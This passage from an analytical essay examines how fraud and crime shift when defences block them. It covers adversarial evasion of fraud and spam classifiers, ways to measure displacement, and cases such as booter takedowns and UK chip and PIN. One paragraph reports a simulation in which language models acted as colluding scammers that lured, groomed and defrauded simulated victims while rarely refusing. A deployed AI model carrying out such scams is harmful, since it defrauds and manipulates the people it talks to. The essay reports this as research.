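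Σ aᵢ·|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where xᵢ records whether word i appears in the ideal message, x′ᵢ records whether it appears in the altered one, and aᵢ is how much the spammer cares about that word. The spammer can test only a limited number of versions, since each test means sending real emails. If even the best version found is too different from the ideal message to be worth sending, the spammer sends the original and accepts that the filter will block it.

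This formula gives a high penalty for replacing "money" with "cash", because the spammer loses one important word and adds another, even though the message works just as well. Li and Vorobeychik therefore group words that have the same meaning or nearly the same spelling, and set no penalty for swaps within a group. Many more altered messages then have a low enough penalty for the spammer to send.

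The same thing could happen at the gift-card shop. Suppose a model gives an order three points if it contains a gift card and two if it comes from a new account, and the shop blocks any order that scores four or more. Credits for online games are almost as easy to resell, but every fraud in the training data involved gift cards, so the model gives game credits no points. A fraudster who switches to game credits cuts the score from five to two and loses only the difference in resale price. This is evasion, despite the term "cross-substitution", because the fraudster is still using stolen cards on new accounts.

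The example also shows why removing features that do little to separate fraud from honest behaviour in past data can backfire. This is standard good practice, because a model with too many features can mistake coincidences for patterns, but some of the removed features are ones that attackers had no need to use until now.

Li and Vorobeychik tested this on two collections of emails and one of internet advertisements. They trained four kinds of classifier on different numbers of features, from five up to 1,000 for the largest collection, and then let a simulated attacker alter the malicious examples. The number of features that gave the fewest errors tended to be higher with an attacker than without one, and evasion could account for most of the remaining errors. The damage grew as the groups of interchangeable features got larger. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) later examined the same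 danger, that selecting fewer features can make a classifier easier to evade.

One remedy is to give the model a single feature for each group. The shop could replace "contains a gift card" with "contains anything the buyer can resell as a code". This change often beat more sophisticated methods on one of the email collections, but it did relatively poorly on the other. It also requires someone to work out in advance which features are interchangeable. Li and Vorobeychik got better results by training the classifier against simulated attackers.

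### Attacks on fraud models

Several recent studies run attacks on fraud-detection models. Their results vary greatly, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), Fok, Zeng and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a public set of 284,807 European card payments, and it caught 92% of the frauds. They assumed the attacker had complete access to the model, so they used its internals to calculate which small change to each feature would make a fraud look most legitimate. The model caught 56% of the altered frauds. Altered payments that fooled this model could also fool a second model of a different type.

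It is unclear whether a criminal could make these changes. To protect cardholders, the publishers of the data had replaced nearly all of the original information with 28 numbers, each combining many details. The attack shifted all 28 by about the same amount, and the result may not correspond to any real purchase.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counted an altered record only if it changed the model's decision and was also valid. For instance, a card could not be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The paper then limited the attacker to changing fields that a real attacker might control.

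On a set of online payments, an attack that respected the validity rules evaded the model about 94 times. When the attacker could not change the payment company's internal data, the number fell to about four. The same restricted attack succeeded about 2,800 times on a set of loan applications, where applicants report their own income and choose the size and purpose of the loan. The loan model predicted default, not fraud. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model is vulnerable when it relies on features that attackers can change.

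The M-score, an older and widely used formula, looks for false company accounts by comparing ratios between reported figures. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) found it relatively robust to adversarial attacks compared with image and language models, although it wasn't designed to resist them.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) models the most realistic attacker, a fraudster who knows roughly how the detector works and what features it uses, but not its internal settings or the past transactions on a stolen card. The fraudster can test a payment only by attempting it, and can lose the card if the payment is refused. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward if it works and gradually shifts towards choices that have worked before.

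Lunghi and colleagues ran it against two common types of model: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. A simple rule also rejected payments with extreme values. The table gives the average success rate on simulated card payments.

| Detector | What the fraudster controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Everything | 15% | 37% | 75% |
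| Random forest | Only the payment itself | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Everything | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | Only the payment itself | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The rows in which the fraudster controls only the payment are more realistic, since a thief can't rewrite the history of a card or a shop. In those rows, the fraudster gained almost nothing against the random forest. After 4,000 attempts, the fraudster had failed about 2,900 times, which would use up a great many stolen cards. The neural network was close to useless against the attack, although it had been just as good at catching ordinary fraud. On real card data, however, attacks on the random forest often succeeded about 90% of the time, even when the fraudster controlled only half of the features.

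An attacker can also choose a different victim instead of changing the payment. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker has already hijacked many accounts at an online shop and can watch their owners' purchases. The attacker uses these records to train an imitation of the shop's detector and work out whose spending habits make fraud hardest to spot. Choosing victims this way increased the amount stolen by 166% when fraudulent purchases were inserted at random. It added only 30% when the attacker also designed the purchases to evade detection, since nearly all of those already got through.

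### Does AI make adapting cheaper?

AI could make it easier for fraudsters to test a detector or to switch to a different kind of fraud. I find the second possibility more convincing.

Attackers who test payment systems seem to be limited more by their supply of stolen cards than by computing power. The neural network in Lunghi and colleagues' attack is tiny by modern standards, with two inner layers of 32 units each. But it needs hundreds or thousands of real attempts, and the bank may block the card used in each one. A more capable AI might learn from fewer attempts, but it would still need stolen cards.

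Scams that rely on persuasion are different, because much of the work is people talking to victims. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested 16 language models as fraudsters working together on a simulated social platform. The agents had to attract victims with public posts, gain their trust in private and get them to transfer money. More capable models were generally more successful, and the better ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, reached 60 to 64% on one measure of success. The models almost never refused to take part, and the one that refused most often did so only 0.3% of the time.

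The study was a simulation, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often real people would fall for the same approach. It also didn't measure what a scam costs to run, or whether criminals who lose one source of income can use AI to move into another. But it suggests that a single general-purpose model can carry out every stage of a scam, work that a card thief would otherwise have to learn or hire people to do. That would make it easier to switch from stolen cards to scams, and today's models are considerably more capable than those in the study.

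Direct evidence from real fraud is much harder to find. Companies that sell fraud detection have a commercial interest in describing AI-driven attacks as a growing threat. Even with an accurate count of such attacks, researchers would also need to know what the fraudsters spent on them and what they would have done without AI.

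## How can a defender tell whether blocked fraud has moved?

The fraud team at the gift-card shop can't watch its attackers test limits or change plans, so it has to infer what they did from its own records. The most obvious record is confirmed fraud on large gift-card orders from new accounts, which falls almost to zero once the rule goes live. It would fall by the same amount whether the fraudsters had all given up or had all moved to hijacked accounts, because the rule stops the orders the team is counting.

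### Why the usual counts mislead

Fraud that gets past the rule can take weeks to show up. A shop often learns that an order was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes the charge, which may not happen until a monthly statement arrives. A shop that suspects fraud earlier can ask the cardholder's bank, but Hutchings and colleagues point out that the bank has little reason to answer quickly, since the shop generally bears the loss on an online card payment.

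Recent losses therefore tend to look too low. Suppose 30% of fraud normally comes to light within two weeks of the order and 90% within eight weeks. The team has confirmed $90,000 of fraud on the orders of one week, eight weeks ago, and $30,000 on the orders of another week, two weeks ago, just after the rule began. Losses seem to have fallen by two-thirds. The team can correct for the delay with

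estimated loss = loss confirmed so far / share normally confirmed by that age

This gives $100,000 for both weeks, so total losses haven't changed.

The correction is accurate only if the new fraud is discovered as quickly as the old. Owners of hijacked accounts may take longer to notice, especially if the thief spends loyalty points that they rarely check. If only 10% of takeover losses are discovered within two weeks, $10,000 in confirmed losses at that point implies a total of $100,000, but a correction using the old 30% share would estimate only about $33,000. The team can therefore underestimate displaced fraud while it is deciding whether its rule worked.

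Orders that the rule blocks never get a true label, because nobody disputes a payment that didn't go through. The team knows how many orders it refused but not how many of them were fraudulent, so a jump in refusals in December might mean more attacks or more Christmas shopping. The missing labels also harm a machine-learning model if the team retrains it only on payments that went through, because the training data contains fewer and fewer examples of the fraud that the rule blocks.

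Other fraud may also be growing for unrelated reasons. If a large batch of stolen passwords goes on sale in the month the rule starts, account takeovers will rise anyway, and the team may wrongly conclude that its rule caused the increase.

### Total loss and a comparison group

The simplest improvement is to judge the rule by total fraud losses, including losses through the call centre and other channels the rule doesn't cover. The total needs a benchmark, because it would have changed even without the rule. In the invented figures below, every kind of fraud grew by 20% over the same period at similar shops that introduced no rule.

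| Monthly fraud loss | Before the rule | Expected without the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card orders | $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Everything else | $200,000 | $240,000 | $270,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $360,000 | $290,000 |

Compared with the benchmark, the rule prevented $100,000 of gift-card fraud, but other fraud rose by $30,000 more than expected. The net saving is therefore $70,000, and 30% of the prevented loss moved to other kinds of fraud. A manager who looked only at gift cards would put the saving at $80,000, while one who compared total losses before and after the rule would put it at $10,000 and conclude that nearly all the fraud had moved.

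Even a company's total fraud loss leaves out fraud against other companies. Hutchings and colleagues note that a shop can see fraud on its own systems in detail, while a bank or an outside fraud-detection firm sees attempts across many targets. If the fraudsters move to another shop, the first shop's figures will look the same as if the fraud had stopped entirely.

Applying the rule to a random half of the shop's accounts and using the other half as a comparison group can be misleading, because fraudsters can move from protected accounts to unprotected ones. Medical trials rarely have this problem, since one patient's treatment is unlikely to make another patient ill. Suppose each half was losing $50,000. The rule cuts losses in the protected half to $10,000, and the fraudsters take the other $40,000 from the unprotected half, which now loses $90,000. The protected half is losing $80,000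 less than the unprotected half, but the shop is still losing $100,000 in total.

The team can detect displaced fraud by varying how much of each market it protects. If the rule covers 20% of accounts in some countries and 80% in others, and unprotected accounts have more fraud in the countries with 80% coverage, fraudsters are probably moving from protected accounts to unprotected ones. The team could also protect whole countries and compare them with unprotected ones, which works better if fraudsters find it hard to switch countries.

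### Letting some orders through

The shop can estimate how much of what the rule blocks is fraud by letting a small random share of the blocked orders go ahead and waiting for disputes. Say the rule catches 10,000 orders a month and the shop lets through 2%, or 200. If 60 prove fraudulent, then probably about 30% of the orders the rule catches are fraud, give or take roughly six percentage points. If a later sample of 200 contains only six frauds, the share has dropped to about 3%, and the fraudsters have largely abandoned that attack.

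A defender can also use the sample to test whether fraud has moved. If takeovers are rising but fraudsters are still attempting as many gift-card orders as before, the takeovers probably come from other people. If the attempts have fallen sharply, displacement becomes more plausible, though the fraudsters may instead have left altogether.

At a loss of $225 per fraudulent order, the first sample would cost the shop $13,500. The sample should not attract more attackers, because a fraudster who succeeds 2% of the time would lose an average of $16 per attempt, based on the earlier figures of $200 gained from a successful stolen-card purchase and $20 spent on each attempt. The shop should choose which cards to let through rather than which orders, or a fraudster could keep retrying the same card until an order went ahead. The method is better suited to purchases that the shop can refund than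 to transfers that could empty someone's savings.

### Staggered introduction

A team that plans to use a rule everywhere can still test whether fraud has moved by introducing the rule in stages. Suppose the shop starts the rule in four countries, two months apart and in random order. It can then compare countries that have the rule with those still waiting for it. If the rule causes a rise in takeovers, the rise should come soon after the starting date in each country. A rise caused by a batch of stolen passwords should appear in all four countries at about the same time. Four rises that each follow a starting date are much harder to attribute to another cause than a single one.

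Switching a rule off and on again is a similar test, but it is harder to interpret. Fraudsters who have already paid to set up for takeovers may keep committing them after the rule is switched off, so if the blocked fraud doesn't rebound, that doesn't prove the rule had no effect.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists often can't run experiments, and may have only a few crime counts from before and after a measure. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised a simple calculation for this situation. It compares a target area A, where the measure applies, with a nearby area B, where displaced crime might go, and a control area C that the measure shouldn't affect. The analyst divides the crime counts in A and B by the count in C, once for the period before the measure and once for the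 period after, and sees how much each ratio has changed. The weighted displacement quotient is

WDQ = (change in B/C) / (change in A/C)

The denominator measures success in the target area and is negative if crime there fell relative to the control. The numerator measures the change in the neighbouring area. Suppose the gift-card shop introduces its rule only on its Belgian site, expects fraudsters to try the Dutch site instead, and uses its Japanese site as the control.

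| Fraudulent gift-card orders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (A) | 200 | 120 |
| Netherlands (B) | 100 | 156 |
| Japan (C) | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Relative to Japan, Belgian fraud fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and Dutch fraud rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Dividing the Dutch change by the Belgian change gives 0.03 / −0.10 = −0.3.

Counting orders gives the same answer. If fraud had grown by 20% everywhere, Belgium would have had 240 fraudulent orders and the Netherlands 120. The rule prevented 120 in Belgium, and 36 extra ones appeared in the Netherlands, which is 30% of the number prevented in Belgium.

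When the measure has reduced crime in the target area, a negative quotient points to displacement and a positive one to diffusion of benefits. Between 0 and −1, the increase in crime nearby is smaller than the reduction in the target area. Below −1, the increase is larger, so the measure has done more harm than good across the two areas. If the measure barely changed crime in the target area, the denominator is close to zero and the quotient can be very large but meaningless.

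The quotient is easy to calculate, but the result depends on which areas the analyst measures. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) applied it to five American housing projects during their redevelopment, with one ring extending 1,000 feet from each site and a second covering the next 1,000 feet. In Washington, the results were consistent across areas and periods and pointed to diffusion of benefits. In Milwaukee, they were mixed, and some indicated displacement. Cahill recommends the quotient as a descriptive tool because it doesn't establish that the intervention caused the change.

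For fraud, its main weakness is that it misses attackers who change method instead of place. In the example, the rule prevented 84 more gift-card frauds in Belgium than appeared in the Netherlands. If the fraudsters had replaced all 84 with account takeovers in Belgium, the quotient would still be −0.3, because none of the counts include takeovers. Fraudsters who moved to Japan would distort it further by raising the control figures, which would make the rule look more successful and the displacement look smaller.

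An analyst can let B stand for takeovers instead of a neighbouring country, but has to guess in advance which attack the fraudsters will choose. The calculation should then use dollar losses, since a takeover may cost far more than a gift-card order. It also needs a third kind of fraud that grows at the same underlying rate but doesn't attract the displaced attackers, and there may not be one.

### What the criminological reviews found

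Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding, such as locks, lighting and cameras. Many evaluations included several checks for displacement, making more than 570 in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type.

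| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In this review, displacement was more common than diffusion for every type except place. Leaving out place, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 checks and diffusion in 52. People often cite the review as evidence that the two are about equally common, which is true of the totals only because almost half the checks concerned place. A fraud team should therefore be careful about relying on the totals for reassurance, since its attackers are more likely to change method or target than location.

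The 26% is the share of checks that found evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains in an appendix, not the share of crime that moved. A check counted whether one crime in ten had moved or nine in ten. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the sizes of the effects. In those studies, when crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

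Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions about whether crime moves to nearby areas. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of police work focused on particular areas and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies of extra policing at small, high-crime locations, 27 of them randomized experiments. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder, and the benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than to be cancelled out there. But only about 40% of the studies reported results on displacement.

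*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, seems to contradict these reviews. It found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). The figures differ from Guerette and Bowers's partly because the two reviews count differently. When a study looks for four kinds of displacement and finds one, Guerette and Bowers count one success in four checks, while CREST counts the whole study as a success. The 91% for diffusion may also be too high, because researchers may mostly look for diffusion when they already have some reason to expect it.

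CREST found very little evidence about displacement other than moves to another place. Only one study found a change of target, in which burglars turned from homes to businesses after residents marked their property. Another study found that when the port of Rotterdam tightened security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, using their access to get round the new checks.

Offenders can also take time to change methods. When one British scheme put gates across the alleys behind houses, burglars began using front doors and other entry points more often, but not immediately. Burglary in the area still fell substantially. Evaluators who stopped after a few weeks would have missed the change, and those who counted only break-ins through the front would have concluded that the gates increased burglary.

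### Metal detectors at airports

Terrorism research clearly shows why it matters which attacks an evaluation counts. American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 analysis by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after their introduction. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack. Using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, they modeled each kind of attack based on the recent history of all kinds, then estimated how the pattern changed after each new policy.

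Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the metal detectors arrived, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift after the metal detectors as one-for-one, from hijackings to other logistically complex attacks such as kidnapping.

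One-for-one describes the number of attacks, not the harm they did. An assassination usually has fewer victims than a hijacked airliner could, so even if another attack replaced every blocked hijacking, total harm may still have fallen. Metal detectors also arrived everywhere at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them, and terrorism changed a good deal for political reasons between 1968 and 1988. According to a review summarized by Public Safety Canada, metal detectors reduced hijackings, but the substitution is only a possibility. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

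CrimeSolutions, a US government website that grades crime-prevention programmes, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. The rating is compatible with Enders and Sandler's results because it covers only hijackings, the attacks that screening was meant to stop.

### Phishing sites and airline tickets

In a 2007 study of phishing website takedowns, Moore and Clayton repeatedly checked reported sites to see how long they survived. Ordinary phishing sites lasted about 62 hours on average. The rock-phish gang accounted for about half of all phishing, and its web addresses lasted about 95 hours. The gang spread its sites across many addresses and many hijacked computers, so removing one left the others running.

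These figures show that offenders can adapt to takedowns, but not how much phishing the takedowns prevent. Measuring that would require comparing the passwords stolen or the money lost with and without takedowns. According to Hutchings and colleagues, later research found that phishers also switched from banks to other online services. A bank that counted only imitations of its own site would have mistaken this shift for success.

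The evidence on airline tickets, where fraudsters moved from stolen cards to loyalty accounts and travel agencies, has the same limitation. The research did not measure how many fraudulent tickets came from each method before and after the move, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size. Total losses may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### McColo and the recovery of spam

Spam is easier to count, because so much of it passes through mail filters. On 11 November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company. Some of its customers had used its servers to control several large networks of hijacked computers, which sent much of the world's spam. Worldwide spam dropped by roughly 70% almost overnight, according to Google's mail-filtering service, but was back to its old level about four months later.

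There was no comparison group, but hardly anything else could explain such a large and sudden drop in spam. Google's figures are also close to a total because they include spam from every network, not just those McColo hosted. They don't distinguish spammers who came back from competitors who took over their customers, so the recovery may include replacement as well as displacement.

The shutdown still did some good, even though spam returned to its old level. If spam recovered at a steady pace over the four months, disconnecting one company spared users the equivalent of about 1.4 months of spam at that level.

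### Blocking macros in Office files

For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files containing macros, small programs that could install malicious software if the recipient allowed them to run. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. It began introducing the change that spring, paused it in July and resumed later that month.

Between October 2021 and June 2022, the security company Proofpoint saw attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fall by about 66% and their use of container files and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175%. Container files, such as disk images, were useful because Windows marked downloaded files as coming from the internet but often didn't mark the files inside a container. A criminal could therefore keep using macros and change only the packaging, which is evasion. Using a shortcut to launch the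 malicious software without a macro is closer to substitution.

The 66% fall in macro attacks and the 175% rise in the others don't show how much of the attack moved, because that depends on how many of each there were to begin with. If there had been 1,000 macro attacks and 100 of the others, macro attacks would have fallen by 660 and the others risen by only 175. Starting from 300 and 200, the fall would be 198 and the rise 350. Proofpoint's period also began before Microsoft announced the main change and ended before most users had it. Much of the shift may therefore have been a response to the announcement, or to a related restriction on an older kind of Excel macro. An evaluation that started from the full rollout would have counted some of the displaced attacks in the "before" period.

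### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have measured the online market for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks in much more detail. In these attacks, many computers flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. "Booter" sites sell them for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared how different police actions affected attacks, using five years of data, in *Booting the Booters*. They used the underlying trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect, then tested whether the count dropped after each action. Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, and prison sentences had no widespread effect. Seizing 15 booter domains in December 2018 worked better, but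 attacks recovered within weeks, and one of the surviving booters took over much of the market.

The cheapest action was among the most successful. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people in the UK who looked for booters (DDoS-for-hire services) that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The comparison with other countries makes this result more convincing than a before-and-after count of UK attacks alone. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

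*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation, and they seized another 13 domains in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Several of the researchers worked with the police, who redirected visitors from the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted. This let the researchers see who was still trying to reach the seized sites.

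The campaign looked like a great success judged by the sites police seized, but not by four separate sources on the number of attacks. Police seized 48 booters in the first wave, and 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the original sites.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after the first wave |
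|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a network security company | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own claims | 55 million | 45 million |

The first three rows cover the kinds of attack booters use most often. All four sources showed a statistically significant drop, which Vu and colleagues put at 20 to 40% overall, but it lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks. All 11 booters it hit came back, after a median of 42 hours.

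Even the six-week drop may overstate the seizures' effect. Attacks often decrease around Christmas, and two of the four sources had also shown a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. A 20 to 40% drop lasting six weeks would mean the first wave prevented the equivalent of one to two and a half weeks of attacks.

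It is less clear who drove the recovery. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so many customers evidently knew where else to look. The two largest booters survived both waves but, unlike in 2018, did not absorb the lost business. Instead, new and smaller booters appeared. Customers bought the same attack from another seller, which is displacement. But nearly half of the sellers hit in the first wave gave up, so new sellers partly replaced the old ones.

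The campaign may have had benefits that the attack counts don't measure. Users of a large hacking forum had mostly stopped describing booters as legal, and seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier. The researchers argue on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers.

### Why online crime seems to move more

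Studies of physical places often find little displacement, while the online cases show attackers returning within days or months. Part of the difference is probably real. A burglar who leaves a familiar neighbourhood has to learn new streets and escape routes. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. A booter can reappear at a new address within hours, and its customers need only follow a link.

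Online suppliers may also have more alternatives ready. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of Telegram channels that advertise servers and other infrastructure to criminals, found that 79% of active sellers offered more than one kind of service. Blocking one kind might leave much of their business intact. However, the study counted advertisements and did not observe a takedown.

The type of offender also matters. Many of the place-based studies look at vandalism, street disorder or opportunistic theft, while spammers and phishing gangs run businesses, as the Philippine importers did.

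But the two groups of studies also measure different things. Most place-based evaluations measure the same offence in a ring around the target area, for a limited time. They would miss a burglar who moved across town or took up online fraud, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that its figures may understate displacement. Researchers who study spam or DDoS attacks can count attacks across much of the internet, wherever they come from. If Vu and colleagues had looked only at the seized booters and their successors, they would have found a lasting reduction of 80 to 90%.

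Selection probably exaggerates the contrast between the reviews and the online cases. The reviews include every evaluation that meets their criteria, whereas the online cases became well known partly because something dramatic happened. A blocked attack is less likely to be written up if the perpetrators simply gave up. Some measures against fraud seem to have worked without much displacement. For example, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign of displacement to a range of other crimes the offenders might have chosen.

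The online figures also don't distinguish between the reasons attacks return to their old level. The same people may have found a way round the measure, others may have taken their place, or demand may have been growing all along. The most useful evidence would combine the broad counts of the online studies with the comparison groups of the best policing experiments. National payment statistics at least give broad totals, in money, for several kinds of fraud before and after changes such as the introduction of chip cards.

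## Where did card fraud go when cards got chips?

A magnetic stripe carries a fixed verification code, so a copy of the stripe works as well as the original card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a different code for each payment. As Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (2013), a thief who records one payment can't replay it, because the next payment needs a new code. The standard for chip cards is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which promoted it.

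The chip shows only that the card is genuine, while the PIN is meant to show that the right person is holding it. A thief who steals a card can copy the signature on the back, but has to find out the PIN some other way.

Neither the chip nor the PIN protects a purchase when the buyer types the card number into a website or reads it out over the phone. They also left a gap in face-to-face payments, because banks kept the magnetic stripe on chip cards so that customers could use them in countries without chip readers. A copied stripe still worked in those countries.

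### The British figures

Britain introduced chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006, and from 14 February 2006 shops were supposed to refuse signatures. Between 2004 and 2006, fraud in face-to-face purchases at British shops fell from £219m to £72m, while card-not-present fraud rose from £150m to £216m. Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model draws on these data.

APACS, then the British payments association, also classified losses by how the criminal had obtained or used the card. In its table, reproduced by Electronic Payments International, card-not-present fraud in 2006 is slightly lower, at £212.7m. The last column adds the latest figures, from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

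| Losses on UK cards, £m | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 109.8 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 594.9 |

The PIN seems to have worked quickly. Losses on cards stolen in the post fell by almost 80% in two years, probably because a thief who intercepts a new card doesn't have its PIN. The chip, which was meant to stop counterfeiting, did less well at first. Counterfeit losses fell by about a quarter, then rose well above their old level.

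How successful the whole programme looks therefore depends on which end year is used. Total losses were £78m lower in 2006 than in 2004, but by 2008 they were £105m higher than in 2004. Because card spending also grew, losses per £100 spent were still lower in 2008 than in 2004. They fell from about 14p in 2004 to 9.5p in 2006, then rose to 12p in 2008.

### Cash machines abroad

Counterfeiting recovered because criminals used the copied stripes in other countries. In December 2005, they stole about £6.5m from cash machines using British cards, £6m of it in the UK. A year later the monthly total was over £9m, nearly three-quarters of it taken overseas. This was evasion, since the criminals still copied stripes and only changed where they used them.

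On these figures, monthly losses at British machines fell by somewhat less than £4m, while losses at foreign machines rose by more than £6m. Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with chips, but chip and PIN had made it easier to steal the data a counterfeiter needs. Anderson and Murdoch (2014), in *EMV: Why Payment Systems Fail*, point out that British customers had previously signed for purchases in shops and used their PINs only at cash machines. A tampered shop terminal could capture the stripe data but not the PIN. Once customers began entering PINs in shops, a tampered terminal could capture both, and most British chips held a copy of the stripe data that it could read.

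Criminals favoured petrol stations because they are open all night and often quiet. In May 2006, Shell discovered that thieves had tampered with terminals at some of its British stations and had taken more than £1m from customers' accounts. According to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*, gangs sent the stolen data to accomplices abroad, who made counterfeit cards and looked for cash machines that couldn't read chips. They preferred withdrawing cash to buying goods, which they would have had to resell at a large discount.

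The same article describes a weakness in the chips that criminals mostly ignored. Most British banks had issued cheap chips with a fixed signature, which a criminal could in principle copy onto a fake chip and use at a terminal that didn't contact the bank. APACS knew of no cases of this. Copying a stripe was much easier, so criminals had little reason to attack the chip as long as stripes still worked somewhere.

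The share of Europe's cash machines that could not read chips then fell from just under half in 2005 to 22% by the end of 2007. In January 2008, British banks began issuing cards whose chips no longer held the data needed to forge a magnetic stripe. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell from £169.8m in 2008 to £47.6m in 2010. Several changes happened at once, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures which mattered most.

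In 2014 the United States still relied on magnetic stripes and accounted for 47% of cross-border counterfeit transactions on British debit cards, according to FICO figures quoted by Electronic Payments International. American shops began switching to chips in earnest in late 2015. British counterfeit losses fell from £36.9m in 2016 to £12.8m in 2019. If the American switch caused much of this fall, it also protected people in Britain, whose banks hadn't paid for it, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

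### Why 45% is not the share that moved

Between 2004 and 2006, card-not-present fraud rose by £66m and fraud in shops fell by £147m. The rise equals 45% of the fall, but this is the share of blocked fraud that moved online only if card-not-present fraud would have stayed at its 2004 level without chip and PIN. That is doubtful, because remote shopping was growing very fast.

Home of Direct Commerce reported an APACS estimate that card-not-present fraud fell from 0.7% of the value of remote sales in 2004 to 0.5% in 2006. Dividing the losses by these rates suggests that remote sales roughly doubled, from about £21.5bn to £42.5bn. If the fraud rate had stayed at 0.7%, losses in 2006 would have been about £300m, far above actual losses. On this benchmark, there was no displacement. The £300m is imprecise because the two rates are rounded, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

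The second benchmark is also uncertain, because online shops were improving their own checks and the fraud rate might have fallen without chip and PIN. If it had fallen to 0.4%, losses would have been £170m. The actual figure was £43m higher, a difference equal to 29% of the fall in losses in physical shops. The estimate can be anywhere from zero to 45% or more, depending on what the fraud rate would have been without chip and PIN, which nobody could observe.

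Card-not-present fraud had already risen by 24% in 2004, according to *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It rose by 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006, so its growth slowed while shops were switching to PINs. It then rose by 37% in 2007, which could be delayed displacement or could have another cause.

Splitting remote purchases by channel gives a better clue. Between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, internet card fraud rose by 5%, from £55m to £58m, while phone and mail-order fraud rose by 116%, from £15m to almost £33m. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud is changing direction* interprets this as fraudsters looking for weaker targets. The growth of online shopping can hardly explain why phone and mail-order fraud more than doubled. However, the fraudsters may have moved to phone and mail order from websites with better checks rather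 than from shops with chip readers.

In 2005 APACS said that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, as Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reported. By 2007 it mainly blamed the growth of internet shopping instead.

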